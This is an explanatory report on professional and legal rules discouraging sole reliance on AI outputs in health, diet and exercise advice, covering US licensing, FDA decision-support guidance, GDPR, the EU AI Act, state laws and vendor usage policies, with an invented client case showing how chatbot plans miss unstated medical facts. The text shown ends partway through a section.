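# Professional reliance on AI outputs in regulated advice, and why relying on them alone is discouraged

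## Who gives regulated advice and how AI outputs enter it

Professionals who give health advice now use AI-generated material such as draft meal plans, suggested diagnoses, patient risk scores, and summaries of long medical records. The term "AI output" covers any such material that bears on advice to a client. The professional who passes on the advice remains accountable for it, and rules in several fields discourage relying on AI output alone.

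In an advisory service, someone with specialised training assesses a client's circumstances and recommends what the client should do. Examples include a physician choosing a drug, a dietitian writing a meal plan, a trainer setting a strength programme, and the work of lawyers and financial advisers. The client usually cannot judge the recommendation unaided, and a bad one can do real damage, which is the standard argument for regulating advisers.

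### Licences, titles and certificates

A government can restrict who does the work, who uses the job title, or both. Physicians are strictly regulated, since every US state requires them to hold a licence. Rules for dietitians range from strict to minimal, depending on the state. The *Overview* from the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, the professional body for US dietitians, describes three forms of state regulation. Under licensure, a state agency issues licences to people who meet set qualifications. The statute always reserves the title for them, and in most of the states that regulate the practice, it also limits how much of the profession's work unlicensed people may do. Under state certification, only certified people may call themselves dietitians, but anyone may do the work. Under title protection alone, as in California, Colorado and Virginia, the state sets no standards of practice.

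An undated issue brief from the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics counts 47 states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia with some form of dietetics law. Minnesota's statute (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes) is typical of the stricter wording in that nobody may use the title "dietitian" or "nutritionist" without a licence from the board. *Personal Trainers and Nutrition Advice* (Helms and St. Pierre, 2025) contrasts Alabama, where only a registered dietitian or nutritionist may give specific guidance on a person's diet, with Arizona, which has no licensure law and lets any professional offer nutrition advice. An unlicensed adviser who gives a client a chatbot's meal plan could therefore be breaking the law in Alabama but not in Arizona.

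No US state requires personal trainers to have a licence, according to *Do You Need a License to Be a Personal Trainer?* (Hamilton, 2026). Several legislatures have considered bills to change that, but none has passed one. Washington, D.C. did pass a licensing law in 2014, but *Locking It Down* (Kilgore, 2015) reported that the city had not enforced it. Trainers can instead get voluntary certification from private bodies that test them. Most gyms ask for it, as do most insurers who sell trainers liability cover. Hamilton writes for a company that sells such certificates, so her emphasis on their value needs some discounting, but she says plainly that the law requires no credential.

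A trainer's exercise advice is not regulated in the way a physician's is, but a trainer may not do work that a statute reserves for dietitians or physicians. Helms and St. Pierre point out that a client can also sue for negligence or misinformation whatever the state's licensing rules, because anyone who gives this kind of advice may owe the client a duty of care.

A professional's scope of practice is the set of tasks that their licence or certification permits. The Evidence Analysis Library's *Scope of Practice for Dietitians, Exercise Practitioners and Health Coaches* (2023) sets out these scopes for advice to adults in the general population. Dietitians may write personalised meal plans, recommend supplements and provide medical nutrition therapy, which is dietary treatment for a diagnosed condition. On exercise, they may share only general public guidelines, and must refer clients who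 want a specific programme. Exercise practitioners may design programmes for apparently healthy people, and for clients with special needs who have medical clearance, but may share only general dietary guidelines. Their clients must go to someone else if they want a personalised diet or supplements, or have a diagnosis such as pre-diabetes. Health coaches may share general guidelines on both subjects and help clients change their habits.

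Certifying bodies can be stricter than the law. Nitschke, writing for the American Council on Exercise (ACE), which certifies trainers, says they should not write individual meal plans, assess clients' nutrition or advise on supplements, even where state law would allow it.

The same rules apply when the draft comes from software. ACE's *The Human Advantage*, an article advising trainers on AI, states that AI can expand a trainer's capacity without expanding the scope of practice. This matters because a chatbot can put a training programme, a meal plan and a list of supplements into a single reply, and no practitioner in the Evidence Analysis Library's table may issue all three.

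### Reliance, override and review

Sole reliance means giving or acting on advice based on an AI output, without an independent assessment by the professional. The term applies even when the resulting decision is right. For example, a physician who forwards a correct AI diagnosis without examining the patient has still relied solely on the AI.

Over-reliance means following a wrong AI output when the professional could have known it was wrong. If nothing in the record, the examination or the literature would have exposed the error, following the output was not over-reliance. One well-studied cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it against other evidence.

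Under-reliance, the opposite mistake, is rejecting or ignoring a correct AI output, as when a radiologist dismisses a correct warning about a scan. It gets less attention in professional guidance, perhaps because it looks like prudence, but a tumour missed through under-reliance is just as harmful as one missed through over-reliance. Reducing one error can also increase the other. A physician who ignored every AI output would never over-rely on one, but she would miss every problem that only the software caught. An override, meaning a professional's decision to depart from an AI output, therefore corrects an error when the output is wrong and creates one when it is right.

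An AI system has a human in the loop when a person must review its output before it takes effect. Some health technology works without this review. *RDs Shaping AI in the Field of Nutrition* (Guo, 2025) describes an insulin pump that uses an algorithm to adjust the dose based on glucose sensor readings, without anyone changing the settings by hand. In most advisory work, a draft or score goes to a professional first. But having a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful review, which requires the reviewer to have the information, competence, time and authority to change the result.

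### The kinds of output

AI outputs differ in how much of the decision they leave to the professional. Software that gives health professionals patient-specific information or recommendations, usually called clinical decision support, can produce several of the kinds of output below.

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely an event is. *Perceptions of Registered Dietitian Nutritionists (RDNs) on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Johnson, Hurt and colleagues, 2026) mentions systems that predict malnutrition and the onset of disease. Such a score does not include instructions. The dietitian has to judge whether the patient resembles the people whose data the developers used to build the score, how high a risk justifies action, and what action to take.

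An image flag marks or labels something in a picture, such as a shadow on an X-ray. In dietetics the picture is often of a meal. Software identifies the foods and estimates portion sizes and nutrients, and Guo describes phone apps that give people with diabetes a carbohydrate estimate from a photograph. The professional can usually look at the same image and form a view, and should check the unmarked parts as well as the marked ones. Some relevant information will not be in the image, such as how much oil went into the pan, so the dietitian still has to ask.

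When software drafts a training plan, the trainer starts from choices it has already made. ACE describes a system for gym equipment that proposes a plan from a member's assessment data and the machines available, which the trainer can then adjust. The trainer has to check each exercise, load and progression against the client, and also consider what the plan would have contained if the software had known more. The second task is harder because the plan doesn't show what is missing. Some trainers also work in the reverse order, designing a programme themselves and then asking a chatbot to criticise it. Kelvin Everitt, a trainer whom ACE interviewed, does this for older clients with medical problems, and says that the criticism has sometimes led him to a different programme.

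General chatbots produce free-text answers in ordinary prose, as do specialised services such as OpenEvidence, which physicians use to search the medical literature. The professional needs to trace the important claims to their sources and reread the question for missing facts. If the question left out a patient's kidney disease, for example, an otherwise sound answer may be bad advice for that patient.

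A summary condenses an existing source, such as a patient's chart, a consultation, or a body of research. AI notetakers that draft the record of a telehealth visit also produce summaries. A reader cannot find an omission without going back to the original, which uses up some of the time the summary saved. Summaries therefore carry a risk, even though they look like the least risky kind of output because they recommend nothing.

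### How many professionals use AI

The fullest figures for US physicians come from the American Medical Association (AMA), which prefers the term "augmented intelligence". Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. It found that 81% use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023.

The 81% and 38% figures are not directly comparable. The 81% combines the 72% of respondents who named at least one use of AI in their practice with another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The 2023 questionnaire had no "unsure" option, so its 38% counts only physicians who named a use. A closer comparison is 38% in 2023, 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026. Even this is approximate, because the AMA lengthened its list of uses from 15 to 17 in the latest round, and it warns that such changes limit strict comparison between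 years. The growth is still very large, and the average physician reported 2.3 uses, up from 1.1 in 2023.

What physicians use AI for is at least as informative as how many use it:

| Use in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
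| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Most of this is text about research, records or correspondence. Only about one physician in six reported using AI to help with diagnosis, the focus of most public argument. But the line between such text and advice is blurry, because a care plan is advice, and a summary of the standards of care can settle a treatment decision as firmly as a suggested diagnosis can. Training has not kept up with use, as 27% of physicians in the same survey had received no AI training from any source.

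These figures are self-reported, and vendors' figures sometimes conflict with them. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) relays OpenEvidence's own estimate that 40% of US doctors use its service daily. Yet in a survey, 39% reported using AI research summaries at all. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless many physicians don't think of OpenEvidence as providing research summaries. Reported use can be much lower outside the United States. In *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, 25% of 1,005 British family doctors said they purposefully used generative AI in their clinical work. That question was narrower than the AMA's, so the gap probably overstates the difference between the two countries.

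The evidence on dietitians is thinner, and much of it concerns opinion. Johnson and colleagues sent a 23-item questionnaire to 185 dietitians across the Mayo Clinic, a large US health system, and 64 replied. They published the results in March 2026 but collected the answers in February and March 2025, before the tools changed considerably. On a scale from −2 to +2, optimism about using AI averaged a neutral 0.1, and scepticism about implementing it averaged 1.0. I would not rely on the second number, because the scepticism items were largely about matters such as cost and training, and an enthusiast might agree with them too.

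Of the 64 dietitians, 52 were concerned about errors in AI recommendations, and only 12 expressed confidence in AI's accuracy, none of them strongly. Yet 38 were comfortable using AI alongside their own clinical judgement. The questionnaire did not measure how many used it this way. Johnson and colleagues cite a survey of dietitians in Saudi Arabia in which 62.7% used AI in their practice, but give no comparable figure for the United States.

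Most figures on trainers' use of AI come from companies with a commercial interest. ACE cites an industry report by ABC Financial in which 64% of surveyed trainers said they already used AI in their business and found it helpful, and 52% used it to help design exercise programmes. *The Human Advantage* (Nealy, 2025) reports on 90 students and graduates of a certification company. Just over half used AI at least several times a week, and about a fifth never used it. Neither survey supports a precise estimate, but together they make it likely that trainers, whom no state licenses, commonly draft programmes with AI.

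Clients also bring AI outputs to professionals, so a professional who never uses a chatbot may still have to respond to a plan that came from one. ACE cites a 2026 West Health-Gallup survey in which a quarter of US adults said they had asked an AI tool a health question. Of those who had done so in the past month, 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise, and only 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of the answers.

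### An invented client

In this invented case, a man of 58 who weighs 80 kg goes to a personal trainer to lose fat and gain strength. He has type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. His eGFR, a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter, is 38. A value that stays below 60 for three months or more indicates chronic kidney disease. He takes a beta-blocker, which slows the heart, and an ACE inhibitor, which lowers blood pressure.

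Trainers normally ask about a client's health and exercise background before designing a programme, which *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Exercise Prescription by Personal Trainers* (2023) describes as accepted practice. This man's trainer asks a chatbot for a plan and enters his age, weight and goal, but leaves out the diabetes, the kidney disease and both drugs.

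## What the rules say about relying on AI alone

The trainer breaks no licensing law by typing that request into a chatbot. Legal questions start when he gives the client the output, and the answers vary because the rules on AI reliance bind different people. A US statute on medical software binds the companies that make the software. European data protection law binds organisations that make decisions about people, licensing rules bind the professional, and AI companies' usage policies bind their customers. The rules also differ in how much reliance they restrict. A rule against relying "primarily" on software covers conduct that a rule against relying "solely" on it would allow.

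### The US exemption and the words "rely primarily"

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices. In December 2016 Congress took some clinical decision support out of that regime. Under the statute, which the US government publishes on its govinfo site, a software function is exempt if it meets four conditions:

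1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
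4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on them.

The fourth condition concerns the maker's intent. This statute does not forbid physicians or other professionals to rely primarily on software. It exempts the maker from device regulation if, among other conditions, the maker shows the basis for the software's recommendations.

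"Primarily" is also a lower threshold than sole reliance. Suppose a physician skims the chart, has a mild doubt about the diagnosis and lets the software settle it. She did not rely on the software alone, because she made some assessment of her own, but she probably relied on it primarily. The statute therefore describes more bad practice than a ban on sole reliance would, but it places no duty on the people who engage in it.

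Congress allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to withdraw the exemption and bring a function back under device law. The Secretary must first find that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, publish a proposed order, and allow at least 30 days for comment. Among other factors, the Secretary must consider whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the recommendation.

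### How the FDA applies the exemption

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's official interpretation of the four conditions. The FDA issued this guidance on 29 January 2026 to replace a version three weeks old, and still listed it as final in September. The guidance is not binding, and a maker may satisfy the statute in another way.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers state who should use the software, for which patients, and with what inputs. They should describe in plain language how they developed the algorithm, what data they used, and how the algorithm performed in clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether their own patients resemble those in the data. The output should also give the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected values.

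One of the agency's worked examples is software that lists treatment options for kidney failure, based on practice guidelines and the patient's diagnosis, test results and demographics from the medical record. It identifies the guidelines, describes how the patient's data match the criteria for each option, and indicates whether any expected information is missing from the record. The trainer's client needed that last feature. Similar software designed to check for a kidney test result would have reported that there was none. A general chatbot given an age, a weight and a goal may write the plan without mentioning that the test is missing.

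Showing the basis of a recommendation doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it. The FDA acknowledges part of this problem when it advises makers to put the information most relevant to the decision first, to avoid overload, and notes that some makers may need to run usability tests. But these steps only make review possible, and the maker keeps its exemption even if a clinician ignores a well-designed explanation.

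The agency excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from the exemption because it considers the professional unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's advice. Its reasoning rests on automation bias, which it says increases when a situation needs urgent action. It divides this bias into errors of commission (following incorrect advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because no prompt appeared).

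The FDA's examples show where this line falls. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from smoking status, blood pressure and similar facts, but it will regulate the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Likewise, it treats software that picks a care pathway for chronic low back pain more leniently than software that does so for acute back pain after an injury.

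This covers only the time that the medical problem allows, and employers often allow less. A dietitian may have a week to settle a client's meal plan but only half a minute in her schedule to look at the draft. The software can still qualify for the exemption, because the FDA asks whether the intended user should have enough time for that kind of task.

### When the software gives one answer

The FDA has generally read the third condition as requiring software to offer a list of options, which leaves the professional a choice to make. Software that issues a specific output or directive fails the condition because it goes beyond supporting a decision. The January 2026 revision softened this position. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reported that the agency will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment.

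The concession applies only where a single option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. The software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use, and software that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment. The agency says a professional should review, revise and finalise the drafted plan.

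There is a good argument for letting software give a single option when only one is appropriate. If one diagnosis is overwhelmingly likely, adding four implausible ones to satisfy a regulator wastes the professional's attention and may teach her to ignore lists. But somebody has to decide that only one option is appropriate, and that is often the clinical question itself. If the software is wrong about this, the professional sees one answer and no sign of the alternatives.

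### Data, users and generative AI

Small differences in the data can change whether the FDA regulates software as a medical device. The FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Software that suggests next steps for a patient with pre-diabetes based on laboratory results can therefore be exempt from device regulation, while software that analyses the monitor's readings remains a device. A dietitian could use both without knowing that the FDA regulates only one.

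The exemption also depends on who the user is. Under the FDA's definition, a health care professional needs a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care, and it must come from a governing body such as a state or territory. Its list of examples doesn't name dietitians or trainers, but it ends with a general reference to other practitioners and allied health professionals. A state-licensed dietitian easily fits the definition. A trainer with a certificate from a private body probably doesn't, because exercise instruction may not count as health care and a private certifier may not count as a governing body.

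The exemption for decision support applies only when the user is a health care professional, so software that gives patients or caregivers recommendations about a disease remains a device. A separate clause of the govinfo text exempts software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle if it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. This clause could cover an app that writes strength programmes for healthy adults, but not one that adjusts a diet to treat diabetes. A similar boundary limits the trainer's own work.

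These rules weren't written with chatbots in mind, and the FDA is still working out how to treat them. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper creates no new requirements, but the agency aims to use the responses to write formal guidance.

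Mondaq also describes two products that draft preliminary chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. Both received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation in 2026, which speeds up development and FDA review but does not authorise their sale. Because both products analyse medical images, they cannot qualify for the exemption, however carefully a radiologist reviews their reports.

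### "Solely" in European data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, for decisions that EU or national law authorises, and for explicit consent. If the decision is based on health data, these exceptions apply only with explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law, and the organisation must also have suitable safeguards.

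In their guidelines on Article 22, European data protection authorities treat human involvement as real only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Otherwise, an organisation could avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk press a button at the end of the process.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, which estimated how likely the applicant was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

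The Court was concerned that otherwise neither company could be held responsible. The bank made the final decision but could not explain the score, and the agency, which could explain it, claimed to have decided nothing. Under the judgment, the question is therefore how much the score determined the result, rather than whether a person took part at the end.

The judgment concerned credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a hospital that buys a risk score from a vendor and almost always follows it. It would matter most for outputs that determine who gets something, such as a place in a treatment programme. It is less clear that the reasoning covers a meal plan, because the client can ignore it and a court might not regard it as a decision with a significant effect. For that reason, much everyday AI-assisted advice may fall outside Article 22, even when nobody has checked it.

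British statute now includes a test for human involvement. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act relaxed the restrictions on many automated decisions but kept tighter ones for decisions based on sensitive data, including health data.

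This is close to the definition of meaningful review used here, but the Act does not list information, competence, time and authority as separate requirements. A British clinic therefore has to argue from the circumstances that its reviewer was meaningfully involved, and a regulator or court can disagree.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias, particularly when the system supplies recommendations for a human decision.

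Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It does not list time among these requirements, although one could argue that a reviewer with no time has no support. A hospital could appoint a well-qualified reviewer with full power to override the system, give her 400 outputs a day to review, and claim to have complied.

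These duties do not yet apply. In the 2026 Digital Omnibus, EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already regulated by other EU safety laws. The original Act classified many medical devices as high-risk through this second route. A general chatbot that writes a meal plan for a healthy adult probably falls into neither group, so Article 14 may never apply to it.

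### What professional bodies expect

The College of Health and Care Professionals of British Columbia (CHCPBC), which regulates dietitians and eight other professions, stated in its *Artificial Intelligence Resource* (2025), "Decisions should not be made solely using AI models." It held practitioners responsible for ensuring that AI output was correct and complete. They were to ask for the references behind an answer and check that these were relevant, current and of good quality. They were also to tell clients about the use of AI and let them opt out.

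The college retired this document on 1 April 2026, when a new provincial statute on the health professions came into force. Practitioners may still find it useful as general information, but it is no longer a standard or official guidance. New standards took effect the same day. They cover all nine professions, and the older profession-specific codes no longer apply (CHCPBC, 2026).

CHCPBC's *Ethics and Practice Standards* (2026) requires practitioners to accept accountability for their conduct and work only within their areas of professional competence. The information they share must be accurate and supported by credible sources, and they must explain the limits of what is known when a patient has a decision to make. These general duties apply wherever the advice came from, so a dietitian who passes on a chatbot's false claim cannot meet them by explaining that the chatbot made it.

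The two documents differ when the AI output happens to be correct. A dietitian who forwards a correct plan without reading it has done something wrong under the retired sentence, because she decided solely on the basis of AI, but she has not breached the new standards' duty to give accurate information. Other duties in the new standards, such as using professional judgement to maintain an evidence-informed practice, probably cover her conduct, but a disciplinary panel would have to work this out from general wording.

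The new code also says practitioners must recognise that their professional obligations take precedence over management policies and directives from organisations they work for. An employer's target of one draft every ten seconds would therefore not be a defence to a complaint about rushed review. This is hard on an employee who did not choose the target, but it gives her a reason to refuse it.

US professional associations have published broader positions. At its annual meeting in June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies stating that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, and that physicians should oversee its use in patient care. The AMA also wants developers and regulators to set standards for how clinical decision support attributes its evidence and explains its recommendations. Such standards would help physicians check an output,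 since a general call for oversight doesn't explain how to do so.

The AMA opposes autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for physician review in insurers' coverage decisions, and it will press for regular audits of the tools insurers use. It also wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic and data behind a refusal of coverage. These are lobbying positions, and state medical boards do not have to adopt them.

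For dietitians, the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics' *Academy and ASN Joint Task Force Publishes Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026) announced in April a resource guide written with the American Society for Nutrition (ASN). The announcement presents the guide as a starting point for evaluating AI tools and directs dietitians to ask how a tool works, whether anyone has reviewed it for bias, and how it fits with professional standards. These questions help dietitians choose a tool, but after choosing one, they still have to decide how much checking each draft needs.

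### State laws on review and disclosure

Several US states have gone further and required review or disclosure by statute. The laws differ in whom they cover, and a rule for one profession often doesn't apply to another.

Texas Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025, is one of the broadest such laws. It allows health care practitioners to use AI to help with diagnosis or to recommend treatment from a patient's record, but they must still act within the scope of their licence or other authorisation. They must also review all records created with AI, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and tell patients about the technology.

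Illinois's 2025 law on AI in therapy covers a narrower subject and sets stricter limits. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and supplementary support, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. They must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. If they record or transcribe sessions and use AI as a supplementary aid, the client must first consent in writing. The law does not cover dietitians and trainers unless their services amount to therapy.

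Senate Bill 1120, a California law, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that determination. An insurer's software also may not rely solely on group data and must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances.

Assembly Bill 3030 covers AI-generated messages about clinical matters that health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices send to patients. Each message must carry a notice that AI produced it and explain how to reach a person. The notice is unnecessary if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. This law therefore requires either disclosure or review, while Texas requires practitioners to do both.

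California's approach is appealing because patients might distrust good advice if it carried a notice even after a physician had properly checked it. But it also gives clinics an incentive to call messages reviewed when they weren't. If a clinic counts a quick click as a review, the patient loses the only warning they would have had.

### AI companies' usage policies

Companies that supply general chatbots also set their own conditions. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including medicine, without human review.

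Anthropic's September 2025 policy sets extra requirements for high-risk consumer-facing uses, including health care. A qualified professional in the field must review the advice before it reaches the consumer, and the organisation must disclose that AI helped to produce it. But the policy does not count wellness advice, such as advice on nutrition or exercise, as health care.

Under OpenAI's policy, the trainer has to know whether the advice requires a licence, and the answer differs between Alabama and Arizona. Under Anthropic's policy, he has to decide whether a plan for a man with diabetes and kidney disease is still wellness advice. Dietary treatment for a diagnosed disease looks much more like medical guidance, and a trainer is not a qualified professional in that field.

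These policies are contracts, so the usual penalty for breaking them is losing access to the product. The company may also be unable to tell whether a licensed person is involved. A client harmed by a bad plan gets no compensation under the policy, although a lawyer might cite it as evidence that the company had warned against this use.

### Scope of practice stays where it was

AI has removed a practical barrier that kept trainers roughly within their scope. A trainer who knew little about kidney disease used to have trouble writing a renal diet. A chatbot can now give him a plausible one in seconds, with potassium limits and a shopping list.

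Licensing laws that restrict practice, however, apply based on the service and who provides it. If a state reserves individual dietary treatment for licensed dietitians, the trainer provides that service when he gives the client the plan, whether he wrote it himself, copied it from a book or generated it with AI. Editing the draft doesn't help him either, because changing the protein target for a man with kidney disease is a dietary decision he isn't licensed to make.

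This is also why human review can fail to solve the problem. The trainer might spend an hour checking every meal in the draft and still lack the competence to review it meaningfully. The reviewer of a diet that treats disease has to be someone whose scope of practice includes such diets, so the sensible course is to refer the client to a dietitian and tell the dietitian about the diabetes, the eGFR of 38 and both drugs.

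The trainer may not notice that he has crossed the line. In a now-retired resource, CHCPBC asked practitioners to consider whether AI had made them feel more competent than they were, and warned that its suggestions could make them feel able to practise outside their scope. That question is also useful to people no college regulates. If a trainer would never have attempted a renal diet without AI, the ease of producing one with it should make him cautious.

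A strict reading of scope of practice can leave some clients worse off. Some will not see a dietitian because of the price or the waiting list, and a generated plan that a careful trainer has looked over might be better than whatever they would otherwise eat. That is an argument for changing the licensing law or having dietitians review plans remotely. Meanwhile, the trainer can still share general dietary guidelines and help the client follow a dietitian's plan.

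### A signature after ten seconds

Suppose the trainer does refer the man to the dietitian. Without having assessed him, she has her software draft a week of meals from his chart and signs the draft after ten seconds. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, she would have read about 40 words of it. She has in effect relied on the software alone, and the table shows how each rule applies to this case. Where a rule covers another profession or an insurer, the table shows how it would apply if the person signing belonged to that group.

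| Rule | Who must comply | Result of a ten-second signature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US exemption, "rely primarily" | Software maker | No breach, if the software let her review the basis |
| GDPR Article 22, "solely" | Organisation making the decision | Probably still an automated decision, if the effect on him is significant |
| UK, "meaningful human involvement" | Organisation making the decision | Probably fails, again only for a significant decision |
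| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Provider and user of high-risk AI | Possibly no breach, if she had the tools, training, authority and support |
| British Columbia standards | Practitioner | Hard to reconcile with her duties, even if the plan is sound |
| Texas SB 1188 | Health care practitioner | Doubtful as a review of the record, and she must still disclose the AI |
| Illinois therapy law | Licensed therapist | Approval, but hardly review |
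| California SB 1120 | Health insurer | A licensed person signed, but it is doubtful that she made the determination |
| California AB 3030 | Health facility, clinic or physician's office | She has not read it, so the message needs the AI notice |
| OpenAI policy | Customer | Unclear whether her involvement was "appropriate" |
| Anthropic policy | Customer | Fails the review requirement, if the plan counts as health care |

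The rules that work best here cover what the reviewer did. California's "read and reviewed" is unusually easy to apply, because a time-stamped log could prove that the reviewer spent only ten seconds on a week of meals, which is too little time to read them. Rules about the software's design work least well, because the maker may have supplied a clear explanation, a list of missing values and an override button that the reviewer never used.

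Ten seconds can be enough, though. If the dietitian had already spent 40 minutes with the man and worked out his protein target, she could check a single number against her own in under ten seconds. A fixed minimum reading time would penalise her and do little about a colleague who leaves the draft open without reading it. "Meaningful" and "appropriate" are vague partly because a regulator has to allow for both cases. The drawback is that a professional may not find out how much review was enough until someone challenges her decision.

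## What AI diet and exercise plans get wrong

How much checking a draft needs depends partly on how drafts tend to fail. The person asking may leave out a fact about the client, or the software may ignore a fact it was given. The software may also have to reconcile two guidelines that give opposite advice, or it may get a number wrong. Even a plan that suits the client at first may no longer suit him a few months later.

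Researchers have tested some of these failures much better than others. Most studies give a model a full description of an imaginary client and ask experts to grade the plan. This reveals little about failures that result from missing information about the client or that appear months later, which may be the ones trainers see most often.

### A fact nobody entered

The trainer gave the chatbot his client's age, weight and goal. Suppose the draft sets protein at 1.6 g per kg of body weight a day, or 128 g for an 80 kg man. This looks normal because advice on keeping muscle during weight loss usually favours plenty of protein. But the man has an eGFR of 38, and the draft's amount is twice the 64 g he would be allowed under a kidney-disease limit of 0.8 g/kg.

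The 0.8 figure comes from KDIGO, an international body that writes kidney disease guidelines. *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* (Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues, 2026) used it as the top of the acceptable range for patients with an eGFR between 16 and 44. The paper treats protein or energy targets outside the proper range as unlikely to cause immediate harm, but they could lead to malnutrition or faster loss of kidney function over time. The client would probably feel fine for months, so the trainer would get no early warning.

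The exercise half of the draft has a similar fault. A common rule estimates maximum heart rate as 220 minus age, which is 162 beats a minute at 58. If the draft sets his training zone at 70 to 80% of that, the zone is 113 to 130. The formula doesn't account for his beta-blocker, which holds his heart rate down during exercise. If the drug kept his real maximum at 130, the bottom of the zone would already be 87% of it, and the top would be an all-out effort. A trainer who saw his pulse stay at 105 might push him harder when he was already working hard enough.

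Both calculations are arithmetically correct, so rereading the draft will not expose either fault.

*More details, less variability?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the detail in a request matters. A mother with no background in exercise science asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4) for a one-month programme for her 15-year-old son. One request gave only his age and the goals of weight loss and fitness. The other added his height, weight, good health and favourite sports, and specified what the plan should contain. She entered each request four times, and 11 specialists in sport and exercise rated the eight programmes without knowing which request had produced each one.

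Safety ratings averaged 3.33 out of 5 for the short request and 3.95 for the detailed one. Ratings for personalisation and feasibility also rose significantly. The rise in expected effectiveness, from 3.68 to 4.07, was not statistically significant.

The extra instructions may have contributed as much to these gains as the extra facts, because the detailed request also told ChatGPT to specify the frequency, intensity, time and type of exercise. The boy was healthy, so the short request left out nothing that could make the advice dangerous. Leaving out a kidney disease presumably matters more than leaving out a liking for basketball, but this experiment could not measure that difference.

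Yang and colleagues' figures give little support to their claim that detailed requests make the programmes more stable. The variation in total scores was 5.97% for the short request and 6.41% for the detailed one, with no significant difference between them. Identical requests repeatedly produced programmes with different exercises and structures. Sometimes the plan on the screen differed from the version ChatGPT offered for download, so a trainer who checks one and sends the other hasn't checked what the client receives.

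In some attempts, ChatGPT responded to the short request with questions about the boy's height, weight and health before it wrote anything else. This is a good way to catch missing facts, but a trainer can't count on it happening every time.

### A fact the software did not use

Even if the trainer tries again and enters everything he knows, the new draft could still contain the zone of 113 to 130, or recommend high-potassium foods to a man whose ACE inhibitor can raise the potassium in his blood. Göz and colleagues found similar mistakes. Some answers gave potassium advice without accounting for an angiotensin receptor blocker, a drug that acts on the same hormone system as an ACE inhibitor. Others set a dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, above the limit for patients with weak kidneys.

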